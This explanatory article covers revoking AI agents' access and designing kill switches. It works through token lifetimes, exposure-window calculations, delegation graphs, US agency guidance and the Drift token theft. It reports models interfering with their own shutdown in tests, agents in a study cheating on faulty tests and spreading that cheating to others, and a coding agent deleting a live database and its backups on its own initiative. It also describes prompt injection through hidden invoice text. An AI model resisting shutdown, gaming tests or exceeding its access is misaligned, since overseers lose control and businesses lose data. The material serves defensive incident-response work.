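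Services can reduce the load by caching the result of each check for, say, 30 seconds, but a revoked token may then work for up to 30 seconds longer. It is better to check tokens only for important actions, such as payments. The ten copies make about 400 payments an hour, so this would add about 400 requests an hour, or about 2% of the number needed to check every action. After its token was revoked, a hijacked copy could still look things up until the token expired, but it couldn't pay anyone.

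The third remedy is for the issuer to notify services when it revokes something. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for one system to send security events to another. Its companion, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines events including the end of a session, a change of credential and a change in what a token permits. The payment system subscribes to these events and refuses copy 7's token as soon as it processes the notice, so ordinary calls need no extra request.

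Every service that accepts the tokens has to subscribe to pushed notices, match each event to the right agent and act on it. A service that never subscribed will keep accepting a revoked agent's tokens. The payment system also can't detect that a notice was lost. Combining notices with short token lifetimes therefore makes sense, because a token will still expire within minutes if its notice is lost.

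Two other proposals cover different parts of the route from the SOC to the payment system. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request that a security incident tool can send to an authorisation server to revoke all of a user's tokens. An analyst would not have to find each token, but the request would be too broad for stopping copy 7 alone. That agent's token names Alice as the user, so revoking all her tokens would lock her out too. The request also goes only to the authorisation server that issued the tokens, so the payment system would still have to be notified.

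For that last step, Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest a token status list. The issuer publishes a list with an entry for each token, and services download it regularly. At one bit per token, a list for a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. A revoked token can keep working at a service until that service replaces its old copy of the list.

### How many calls an agent can make before it loses access

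The exposure window is the time between an agent's first harmful action and the moment it can no longer act. It has three parts:

exposure window = detection time + decision time + propagation time

Detection time runs from the first harmful action to the alert, and decision time from the alert to the revocation command. Propagation time is how long the command takes to have an effect at the services the agent uses. Multiplying the window by the agent's rate of action gives the largest number of calls it can make:

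calls = rate × exposure window

Suppose monitoring software detects a fault in the invoice agent after 60 seconds and automatically revokes its access, with no decision time. With one-hour tokens, the worst case is 5 × (60 + 0 + 3,600) = 18,300 calls. The table compares this with five-minute tokens and with a pushed notice that takes effect in five seconds. It also shows the results if a person takes ten minutes to decide.

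| How access ends | Automatic revocation | Ten-minute human decision |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens expire | 18,300 calls | 21,300 calls |
| Five-minute tokens expire | 1,800 calls | 4,800 calls |
| A notice takes effect in five seconds | 325 calls | 3,325 calls |

The ten-minute decision adds 3,000 calls in every row, which is 14% of the total with one-hour tokens and 90% with a five-second notice. With one-hour tokens, a company can therefore reasonably give an analyst time to think. A company that pays for fast notices but always waits for a person to decide wastes much of that money. Moving from five-minute tokens to notices then reduces the worst case by less than a third, compared with more than four-fifths if revocation is automatic.

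An automatic response could suspend the agent's payments within seconds while an analyst decides whether to revoke the rest of its access. A false alarm would then delay some payments by ten minutes, and a correct one would stop the most expensive actions almost at once.

The figures apply when all ten copies misbehave together, as they might after a bad change to their shared instructions, and every copy renews its token just before the revocation. If only copy 7 misbehaves, the figures fall to a tenth, so one-hour tokens would allow 1,830 calls. If all ten misbehave but their tokens expire at evenly spread times, one-hour tokens with automatic revocation would allow about 9,300 calls.

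Most of these calls are look-ups, so the number of payments better indicates the possible loss. At 400 payments an hour, the automatic column would include about 407 payments with one-hour tokens, 40 with five-minute tokens and seven with a notice. If every payment were fraudulent and just under the $5,000 limit, the company could lose about $2 million with one-hour tokens and $36,000 with a notice.

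*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) gives a similar formula for the number of operations an agent can perform after its authority is revoked: the agent's rate of operations multiplied by the sum of the token's lifetime and the propagation delay. The formula counts from the revocation, so it leaves out detection and decision time. Adding the lifetime and the delay makes sense if the revocation command first has to reach the token issuer, because an agent could renew its token just before the command arrived and then use the new one for its full lifetime. With five-minute tokens and a five-second delay, the delay would add 25 calls to the table's 1,800.

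Sixty seconds is also an optimistic assumption for detection time. If the SOC takes a full day to notice the fault, the invoice agent makes 432,000 calls before anyone responds, and a one-hour token adds only about 4% more. Faster revocation helps most when a company already detects problems quickly.

### Refresh tokens, copied keys and open sessions

Agents that work for longer than an hour often hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that they exchange for new access tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid point out that refresh tokens let a provider stop issuing new access tokens without making every access token revocable. But staff have to revoke the refresh token too, because if they cancel only the access token, the agent or a thief can use the refresh token to get another within a second.

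An agent's access usually rests on several credentials, and withdrawing one can leave others untouched:

| What staff withdraw | What ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Calls to services that ask the issuer | Calls to services that check offline, and renewal with a refresh token |
| Refresh token | The supply of new access tokens | The current access token, until it expires |
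| Agent's account | New logins | Sessions already open, and API keys created earlier |
| API key | Calls with that key | Other credentials that someone created with it |

Open sessions are easy to forget. When an agent logs in to a web application through the company's identity provider, the application may start its own session, which can last all day. Disabling the agent's account prevents the next login but does not necessarily end that session. Wes recommends asking the owner of one critical application whether disabling an identity also ends the application's sessions, and treating an unclear answer as a sign that the revocation process is incomplete.

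Attackers can also use stolen credentials to create new ones. Wes describes a test by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in which staff acting as attackers used a stolen refresh token to create a new credential for an application. The new credential still worked after the organisation's response, which had focused on the original user. CISA found that two organisations lacked mature procedures for revoking stolen tokens. An investigator who finds a stolen token should search the logs for everything its holder created, including keys, accounts and permissions for other applications.

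Work that an agent has already handed over is even harder to recall. Suppose copy 7 adds a fraudulent payment at 10:42 to a batch that the bank will process at midnight. At 10:43 the analyst revokes all of copy 7's credentials. The payment still goes out unless somebody cancels it, because the bank checked the company's authority when it accepted the batch and doesn't check again.

Zhu and Wang (2026) analyse this kind of failure in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. In their main example, a controller cancels a task, revokes its token and sees its process exit. All three steps succeed, but a queue has already accepted a message from the task, and a worker program on another machine later acts on it. They also note that cancellation in MCP and in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, is a request and does not guarantee that the work has stopped.

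In their remedy, the company first stops issuing new authority under the withdrawn permission. Each service that can cause a real effect then installs a barrier that refuses any later action depending on that permission. In their tests, the late action went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the authority. When the barrier was in place, it blocked the action, even after a restart. The tests were simulations without real outside providers, so they show that the design can work but not that banks or cloud services would install such barriers.

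Zhu and Wang's system can also report that the outcome is unknown, for instance when an outside service doesn't reply. It never treats a timeout as success. A SOC could follow the same rule without adopting the rest of the system, by keeping an incident open until each service has either confirmed that the agent's access is gone or refused a test call.

### Revocation along a chain of agents

If Alice resigns, closing her account doesn't directly stop the invoice agent, because the agent has its own identity. But its tokens list Alice as the person it acts for, and she no longer has any authority to delegate. The authorisation server should stop issuing tokens in her name, and the exchange-rate helpers that copy 7 started for her should lose their access too. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that revoking a delegation should also invalidate every later delegation that depends on it.

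The company may still want the invoices paid, so Alice's manager can give the agent a new delegation, preferably before her last day. If Alice left for another job, the company still owes the money for any payments she approved that the agent has not yet made, so it should let them go through. If it dismissed her for inventing suppliers, it should hold them all. A rule that runs automatically when an account closes can't distinguish these cases unless someone records why the account closed.

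An agent may also have a second valid source of authority. Suppose the company replaces its two-minute helpers with one permanent exchange-rate agent, which serves both the invoice agent and a travel-expenses agent, and which uses an agent run by an outside data supplier. If the company withdraws the invoice agent's delegation and cuts off everything below it, the exchange-rate agent stops, and so do expense claims in Swiss francs.

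VERA, the system that Liu and colleagues propose, is meant to avoid this. It treats agents as points in a graph and each delegation as an arrow, or edge, from one agent to another. Staff revoke an edge and not an agent. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of valid delegations leads to it from a trusted starting point. If *G* is the whole graph and *e* is the revoked edge, then:

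agents that lose authority = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

Here, reach(*G*) is the set of agents that some valid chain reaches. When the company revokes the edge from the invoice agent to the exchange-rate agent, a valid chain still reaches the exchange-rate agent through the travel-expenses agent, so no agent loses authority. The invoice agent can no longer request exchange rates, and the other agents keep working.

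A cascade that cuts off everything below the revoked edge would wrongly stop the exchange-rate agent and the supplier's agent. A cascade limited to the company's own systems can stop too few agents. If the invoice agent had been the only customer, both agents should have lost their authority, but this cascade would have ended at the company's boundary and left the supplier's agent with access.

When several edges are withdrawn at once, the program has to remove all of them before it works out which agents it can still reach. Suppose the SOC withdraws both edges into the exchange-rate agent during an incident. A program that considers each edge separately finds that the agent still has the other source, so it cuts off nobody, although the agent has no authority left. In random graphs with many shared agents, Liu and colleagues found that combining separate results in this way missed at least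 one agent in about 21% of cases.

Liu and colleagues also tested VERA on workflows built with LangGraph, a popular agent framework. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each. Thirteen of the 25 included an agent with more than one source of authority, and in eight the sharing crossed organisational boundaries. In all 320 revocations where an agent had another source, VERA kept the agent working, whereas the full cascade stopped it. The researchers designed these workloads themselves, so the results confirm the logic but give little idea of how often companies will meet the problem.

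VERA's rule fits cases where any one source of authority is enough, but not the payment that needs consent from the warehouse clerk, Alice and her manager. There, the agent should lose its authority to pay if any of the three withdraws consent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such arrangements need different rules. They also leave other systems to deliver revocation notices, so an agent that should lose its authority may keep acting until the notice arrives.

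When an agent loses one source of authority, it must not use another to finish work that began under the first. If the SOC revokes the invoice agent's delegation because of fraud, the exchange-rate agent should drop the invoice agent's queued requests but can continue to serve travel expenses. Zhu and Wang would let such a job continue only after an explicit, recorded switch to authority that is sufficient without the withdrawn source. Zhou and Zhang add that a cached result can outlast an agent's right to read the original. For example, revoking access to supplier contracts doesn't remove prices the agent has already copied into its memory.

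### What NIST and CISA recommend

NIST published its final guidance on protecting tokens, developed with CISA, on 15 September 2026. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses US federal agencies and their cloud providers, but commercial companies can also use it. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, reports that access and identity tokens should last no more than an hour and that services must reject expired ones. Every token must also specify its audience, and nobody should write tokens to logs, where a thief could find them.

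An hour is a reasonable limit for an office worker, who might approve a few dozen payments in that time. But the invoice agent could make 18,000 calls in the hour after revocation, so a company should treat an hour as the upper limit and set a much shorter one for agents that move money. The December 2025 draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid similarly recommended shorter lifetimes for more sensitive resources, and suggested single-use or very short-lived tokens for high-risk applications. It also recommended extra protection for refresh tokens that software uses, such as tying them to a registered device.

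Much of the final guidance concerns the keys that sign tokens. An attacker with a stolen signing key can keep making new tokens, so revoking them one at a time doesn't stop the attack. The guidance cites foreign attackers who forged tokens with such a key and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. Only withdrawing the key solves the problem. Once services have deleted their stored copies of the matching public key, every token signed with the withdrawn key becomes invalid, including legitimate ones. According to Mascellino, NIST and CISA want organisations to replace signing keys at least every 90 days in high-impact systems and within a year elsewhere. They also want each key to cover as small an area as is sensible, which would limit the disruption when a key is withdrawn.

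According to *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026), the guidance makes cloud providers responsible for protecting the signing keys, issuing the tokens and supplying security features, while customers configure those features and review permissions. Revocation can easily fail when the work is split this way. For example, a provider may offer pushed notices that a customer never switches on, and the customer may discover this only during an incident. The draft would have required providers to tell agencies how far revocation reaches and how it is done, and any company would do well to ask its own provider the same questions.

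The guidance covers signed tokens that AI agents use, but Mascellino notes that it excludes the wider risks of agents' access, for which NIST and CISA are still developing guidelines. Pogorelec adds that systems without this kind of signed token are outside its main scope. This gap is large because the Cloud Security Alliance's survey found fixed API keys among the most common credentials for agents. An API key may have no expiry date, so a one-hour limit on tokens does not help a company whose agents use only keys.

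### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, which sells sales software. Its customers connected it to other services, including Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. Drift held tokens that gave it access to these services. In 2025, attackers stole OAuth access and refresh tokens associated with Drift, according to The Hacker News (2025). Salesforce accepted the tokens as it would have from Drift, so the attackers did not need to trick the agent or guess a password.

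The attackers used the tokens to take data from Salesforce customers from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Some of these may not have lost data.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App* reports that Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce. That was twelve days after the first known use of the stolen tokens. A one-hour limit on access tokens would have helped little by itself, because a thief with a working refresh token can renew access every hour. Tying the refresh tokens to a private key that only Drift held would have been a better defence, provided the attackers could not steal the key too.

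The first revocation did not cover every compromised token. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) initially described an attack on Salesforce data. On 28 August, eight days after Salesloft's announcement, they added that the attackers had also compromised tokens for Drift Email, and told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen. Companies that had considered the incident closed had to check their other connections.

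The wider response took Drift out of service for many users. According to the cloud-security company Wiz (2025), Google revoked the affected tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace, its office software. Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens and removed the app from AppExchange, Salesforce's app store. These measures applied to the whole product, so customers whose data the attackers never touched presumably lost the connection too.

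Cutting off everyone was probably right. Nobody could quickly tell which tokens the attackers held, and a company can recover more easily from a few weeks without a sales chat agent than from the theft of its customer records. The decision would be harder for an agent that pays wages or orders medicine.

Wiz advised customers to replace the credentials of every outside application connected to Drift, not only those for Salesforce. A company that had created separate credentials for Drift could simply replace them, but one that had connected it with a shared API key first had to find every other program that used the key.

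## Kill switches: what they stop and who may use them

A kill switch is a prepared procedure that ends an agent's ability to act by stopping its process, cutting off its access, or both. Staff decide in advance what to cut, for which agents and on whose order, and test that it works. This should spare a company some of the improvisation that followed the Drift theft, when the companies involved widened their response over several days as they learned which tokens the attackers held.

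### What a switch can cut

Staff can cut off copy 7 of the invoice agent in four places:

| What staff cut | Effect on copy 7 | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Process | It stops reading invoices and choosing actions | A thief can still use a copied token, and the company loses anything held only in memory |
| Credentials | Services refuse its calls once they learn of the revocation | The process keeps running and may find another key |
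| Network | Its calls no longer leave the machine | A copied token still works elsewhere, and staff may lose their own view of the machine |
| Tools | It can read and plan but no longer pay | An agent that can run commands may find another route to the payment system |

Blocking an agent's network calls is often the fastest way to cut it off. If all its calls pass through a gateway, a program that forwards or refuses them, staff can block a single copy of the agent there almost at once, even while that copy's token remains valid. They can then revoke its credentials and end its process.

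A company does not always control all four. If a vendor runs the agent on its own servers, Alice's company can withdraw the agent's access to its systems, but it has to ask the vendor to end the process.

Some models interfered with their own shutdown in tests by Palisade Research, whose work the Future of Life Institute (2026) cites in advice to NIST. The kill switch must therefore be outside the agent.

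### One copy, one agent or every agent of a kind

A switch's reach can be one instance, all the copies of one agent, or every agent of a kind, such as all those that use the same model. The right reach depends on whether the fault lies in one copy, in the system prompt that all ten copies share, or in the model. If the fault came with a new model, the customer-service agent on the same model may have it too. Staff can find that agent quickly only if the register records which model each agent uses.

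An analyst rarely knows the cause when the first alert arrives. Agents also read each other's work, so a fault in one copy may spread to others.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads in this way. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents solved programming problems that each had one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

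When agents on the model GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats was a weak defence. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though it was nearly always labelled "rejected".

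Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent in each that cheated in every round. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

If invoice agents behave similarly, stopping copy 7 will not be enough once other copies have read its work. The SOC should also check which agents opened that work and remove it from any shared record, because agents can still copy work labelled "rejected". Warnings help if they come early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after an honest agent posted a warning, and two after a second warning. But when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

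These results are too narrow to justify stopping every agent whenever one misbehaves. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, the cheating stopped on the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

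### Responses short of a full stop

Many alerts justify something milder than a stop. A company can prepare four responses, in order of how much work they interrupt:

| Response | What happens to copy 7 | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | A person confirms each payment | All its work, more slowly |
| Narrow permissions | It can pay only up to $500, or not at all | Look-ups and perhaps small payments |
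| Pause | Staff suspend its process and block its calls but keep its memory | Nothing, until somebody resumes it |
| Stop | Staff end its process and revoke its credentials | Nothing, and a replacement has to start afresh |

Approval is practical only for a few agents at a time. If a person needs 30 seconds to check a payment, checking the 40 payments copy 7 makes each hour takes 20 minutes. Checking the 400 payments all ten copies make each hour would take more than three hours, and consent fatigue would soon set in.

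### From the first alert to a restart

At 14:00:00, copy 7 reads an invoice with hidden commands and pays it without looking up a purchase order. This breaks the SOC's rule requiring a look-up before every payment and triggers an alert at 14:00:05. A playbook blocks copy 7 at the gateway, suspends its process and notifies the analyst on duty and the agent's owner. Copy 7 has made about three calls by then, and the other nine copies keep working.

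The analyst reads the invoice and finds the hidden text at 14:06. Without the automatic pause, copy 7 would have made about 180 calls in those six minutes, including four payments.

Before she ends the process, she saves the evidence: the invoice file, the log entries, a list of any sub-agents and queued jobs, and a copy of the process's memory, which contains the instructions and documents the model was working from. Ending the process would erase that memory. Pausing the agent gives her time to copy it and prevents the agent from doing more harm. If she cannot pause the agent and it is still sending money, she should end the process at once, even though she will lose the memory.

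She then revokes the access and refresh tokens, ends the process and sends each service a test call to confirm that it now refuses copy 7. Somebody in accounts payable cancels the fraudulent payment before the bank processes the midnight batch.

Staff should rehearse this confirmation before they need it. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide to defending against fast outside attackers, recommends a test with a practice account. In the test, staff block new logins to the account, end a session that is already open, and check that other users can still work.

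If the company resumed copy 7, the hidden text would still be in its memory. A new copy should start from the approved package, with new credentials and an empty memory. Vaid's results offer some support for a fresh start. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, 39% cheated.

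Staff also have to remove the invoice from the mailbox, or the new copy will read it too. They should then fix the weakness that let the payment through, for instance by having the payment system refuse payments without a matching order. For the first hour, a person could approve each of the new copy's payments.

### What US agencies recommend for rogue agents

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for managing what Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, calls rogue AI agent incidents, and divides the work into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting.

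Much of the preparation concerns kill switches. The agencies want a written policy that matches responses to defined scenarios, software that can enforce it automatically, and ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly. They also recommend drills and a monitored gateway for any network access an agent needs. The response stage covers evidence and shutdown. For the recovery stage, the agencies ask organisations to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.

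Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the guidance also recommends that executives be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff brief them on the risks. Their involvement makes sense for a laboratory whose model has broken into another company's systems, as several did last summer, but waiting for an executive would be far too slow when stopping one copy of an invoice agent.

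The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but it may also apply to companies that deploy them. The NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices.

Its definition of an incident is too narrow for a SOC. A "control incident" must involve significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, and the agencies count a prompt injection as an instruction. Copy 7's payment on Thursday would therefore fall outside the definition, while the same payment by an agent that nobody had tricked could fall inside it. The analyst cannot tell at 14:00:05 whether the agent was tricked, so the same switch has to work in both cases.

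*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) objects that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do ask organisations to set up channels where outsiders can report incidents and to coordinate with those affected. But these practices are voluntary, and a company under attack from somebody else's agent has no kill switch for it. The company can only block the agent from its own systems and hope that the operator responds. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists subjects for future work, including the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users, and an update of NIST's general guidelines on incident response.

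### When a stop is worth its cost

A SOC that stops an agent on a false alarm disrupts good work, and one that ignores a true alarm lets the harm continue. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is right, *C* the cost of a wrongful stop and *H* the harm that a rightful stop would avert. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and carrying on has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Stopping is cheaper when:

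*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

If only 1% of alerts are right, as in the earlier example of ten bad sessions in a million, *H* must be more than 99 times *C* for a stop to pay. A cheaper response lowers the bar. Suppose a hijacked copy 7 would cost the company $50,000:

| Response | Cost if the alert is wrong | Worth it if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Pause copy 7 for ten minutes | $100 | 0.2% |
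| Stop copy 7 for a day | $2,000 | 3.8% |
| Stop all ten copies at the end of the month | $50,000 | 50% |

If the alert has a 1% chance of being right, the company should pause copy 7 but not yet stop it. If the analyst finds something odd during the pause and now puts the chance at 30%, she should stop copy 7 but leave the other nine running.

The large organisation gets 1,000 false alerts and about ten true ones a day. At the same prices, stopping an agent for a day after every alert would waste $2 million to avert about $500,000 of harm. Pausing the agent instead would waste only $100,000, provided that analysts check each alert before the pause ends.

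*H* includes only harm that has yet to happen, so it shrinks while the SOC decides what to do. If copy 7 has already sent most of the money it is going to steal, stopping it prevents much less harm than it would have ten minutes earlier.

Companies will rarely know these numbers well, but rough estimates can still separate a $100 mistake from a $50,000 one. Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for Amazon's cloud customers, advises companies to build a decision tree before an incident. It should cover what they can isolate without breaking live systems (roughly *C*) and what doing nothing would cost (roughly *H*).

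### Automatic and human triggers

The main argument for an automatic trigger is speed. The FBI cites security firms' figures showing that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached, and that data theft in the fastest quarter of intrusions took 72 minutes. A company that needs an hour to find a manager at night may respond too late, and agents act even faster than these intruders.

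A person, however, may have information the monitoring software lacks, such as that the quarter ends today or that engineers changed the model this morning. A model change is especially dangerous with an automatic trigger because it can raise alerts about all ten copies at once. A playbook that stopped each copy in turn would halt all payments, even though each stop looked minor on its own. The formula doesn't account for this if the company always uses the cost of stopping a single copy, because losing the tenth copy costs much more than losing the first.

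The FBI says people should decide in advance which protections act automatically, and remain responsible for those choices. An automatic stop is then also a human decision, made with more time to think but less knowledge of the case. This works better when staff can describe beforehand what should trigger a stop. They can do that for a payment without a purchase order, but hardly for payments that "look strange".

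It makes sense to automate narrow pauses and leave wide or lasting stops to people, unless the written conditions for such a stop are very clear. The FBI similarly advises companies to start with narrow, reversible protections, set a review time for each, and decide which may lapse on their own. For example, a pause on an agent that answers questions about the holiday calendar could end automatically after half an hour, while a pause on one that handles payments should stay until somebody has reviewed it.

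An AI monitor can trigger a pause, but it should not be the only trigger. Johnson reports that the October guidance warns against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain other models. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told Congress the same month that leading AI companies do almost that in their tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Simple rules and a button that people can press are useful backups because hidden text that fools a model will not work on rules or people in the same way.

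### When the SOC and the business disagree

On the last working day of the month, copies 3 and 7 pay invoices without purchase orders. The SOC wants to stop all ten copies. The head of accounts payable refuses, because 300 suppliers expect their money today.

The SOC is the better judge of whether there is an attack and how far it might spread, and accounts payable knows what harm a stop would do. The SOC will be blamed for a theft but probably not for late payments, and the reverse is true of accounts payable, so each side is likely to exaggerate a little.

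The FBI's guide divides authority sensibly. The responder on duty has a written list of steps that need no permission, such as disabling an account. Any action that could interrupt an essential service is left to the person with authority over that service. That person writes down beforehand when they would take it offline, for example if an attacker is confirmed to have control or data theft is in progress, and names somebody to decide in their absence.

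For the invoice agent, this could mean that an analyst may pause any copy, while the owner decides whether to stop all ten unless the written conditions are already met. The owner could write conditions so strict that nothing ever meets them, so someone outside the department should approve them.

If the two sides still disagree, the pause should stay in place while a named executive decides, within perhaps fifteen minutes. A company can usually make a delayed payment the next day, but it may never recover a stolen one. In this case, the executive could stop copies 3 and 7 and let the other eight continue, with a person approving every payment above $1,000.

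Restarting an agent should require both its owner and the SOC to agree, because the owner has a reason to hurry and only the SOC can tell whether the cause is gone. Alice should also be able to pause her own agent, since she may well be the first to notice if it pays a supplier twice, and a mistaken pause does little harm.

### How many companies have a working switch

In November 2026, the survey platform Gather asked 214 leaders whether they could cut off an agent with a single action, and two in three said they could not. They would need to take several actions in different systems, according to *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026). At more than a quarter of the companies, agents already do most of their work without human approval.

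Companies that had named an owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to have a one-move switch. Zorz notes that the survey cannot show which came first. Well-organised companies may be more likely to have both. Zohar Alon, the chief executive of the security company NewCore, argues that if the identity provider records the owner as part of the agent's identity, staff can shut the agent down in one action and know whom to call. He would refuse a credential to any agent without an owner.

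NewCore has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It sells identity security for employees and agents, and it raised $66 million at a $300 million valuation, according to *NewCore raises $66m to give AI agents an identity* (Dina, 2026). NewCore (2026) also presents the findings as its own study. Alon's rule is still sensible, but a single button at the identity provider may leave open sessions and old API keys working, so a "one-move" switch is reliable only if a test confirms that it works.

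Half of the leaders named at least one action that should need approval but that their agents can take without it. Alon blames controls that can only allow or block an action, because teams allow the action when blocking it would halt the work. This fits the case for milder responses, because a company whose only other option is a full stop will hesitate to use it.

*AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (International Business Times, 2026) describes a survey by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than half of chief executives said their organisations could shut an agent down immediately if something went wrong. The article also reports that 99% of organisations using agents had experienced an incident or a near miss. In *The AI agent kill switch problem*, Livingston (2026) reports that 41% of organisations say an agent has led to a security incident. The 99% figure includes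 near misses, which almost any company can remember, and this helps explain the gap.

### A half-paid batch, a provoked stop and a chemical plant

Suppose the SOC stops the invoice agent during a run of 400 payments. The agent has sent 230, and the bank has confirmed 226 of them. Nobody yet knows whether the other four went through. If a new copy starts the run again from the beginning, the company may pay more than 200 suppliers twice. If it starts at number 231, up to four suppliers may get nothing.

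The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique number and have the bank ignore repeats. The new copy can then safely resend all 400. Without such numbers, staff have to check the four uncertain payments with the bank before a person or another agent takes over the rest. The company can also choose at what point in its work the agent stops. If the behaviour is merely odd, the agent can finish and record its current payment first. If an attacker may be in control, that payment could be the theft, so the SOC should stop the agent immediately and sort out the records later.

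An attacker might also trigger the switch deliberately, much as people can lock others out of their accounts by typing wrong passwords until the system blocks them. For example, somebody could send Alice's company invoices full of suspicious text so that the SOC keeps pausing the agent. If each pause costs $100, fifty such invoices a day would cost the company $5,000 a day and the sender almost nothing.

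The false alarms could also help a real attack succeed. Alice's company normally gets about ten alerts a day, of which 1% are correct. If an attacker provoked fifty more a day, that share would fall below 0.2%, just under the level at which even a ten-minute pause is worthwhile. A company that followed the formula mechanically would switch off its automatic pauses, and the attacker could then send the invoice that carries the real attack.

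To prevent this, the trigger should depend on what the agent does rather than on what it reads. If copy 7 ignores the commands in a suspicious invoice, the company can set the invoice aside and let copy 7 continue. If copy 7 obeys them, the pause is justified, but the playbook must still require staff to set the invoice aside. Otherwise each new copy will pick up the same invoice, which could stop the agent all day.

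The company can also limit automatic pauses to, say, two of the ten copies in an hour, so that an attacker cannot halt all payments by provoking pauses. But this would help an attacker who had taken over all ten. Once the playbook reaches the limit, the remaining copies should need approval for every payment until a person decides what to do.

At a chemical plant, shutting an agent down completely may be more dangerous than leaving its fault uncorrected. If the agent adjusts the flow of cooling water to a reactor and staff shut it down, the valves may stay where they are while the reactor heats up. If a wrongful stop costs $10 million and a rightful one averts $1 million of harm, the security operations centre (SOC) should be more than 91% sure that a stop is justified before it acts.

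The better solution is to make stopping the agent less harmful. The switch can hand the valves to a simple control program or a human operator and leave the sensors running. A plant needs a safe fallback like this before it gives an agent control of the valves. The FBI notes that a restricted mode is safer than a full stop for some industrial and safety systems, and wants the person with authority over the service to coordinate with the operators who run it. An analyst in an office should not take such a step alone.

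### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for running car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted the company's live database, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It used a root API token, which gives the widest access.

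Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* quotes Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, as saying that the agent met an obstacle and decided on its own to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. A single call removed the database and all the volume-level backups, and PocketOS's customers lost access to their reservations.

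A kill switch would almost certainly not have stopped the deletion. Even if an alert had arrived in five seconds and an automatic revocation had taken effect five seconds later, the deletion would already have finished. A faster switch would not have helped much either, because the agent had to send only one call, and once Railway had accepted it, ending the agent's process or revoking its token would not have cancelled the deletion.

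When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* adds that the agent said it had guessed instead of checking. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. But if the agent did have those rules, they did not stop it. A token without permission to delete live data would have made the call fail.

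Several safeguards could have prevented the loss or made it easy to repair. PocketOS could have given the agent a token that worked only in the staging environment. Railway could have required a person to confirm the deletion of a live volume. Backups under a separate account would have survived the deletion, and the FBI advises keeping backups offline and unalterable where practical. A 24-hour delay before a deletion became final would have made a kill switch useful, because staff could have stopped the agent and cancelled its request.

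*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which Crane posted as lifeof_jer, blames systemic failures at two of his vendors. Railway's response partly supports him. Its founder said the call had gone through an old interface, which the company has since patched. Railway also says it recovered the data. But PocketOS also had an agent working on a test task that could use a token for its live systems.

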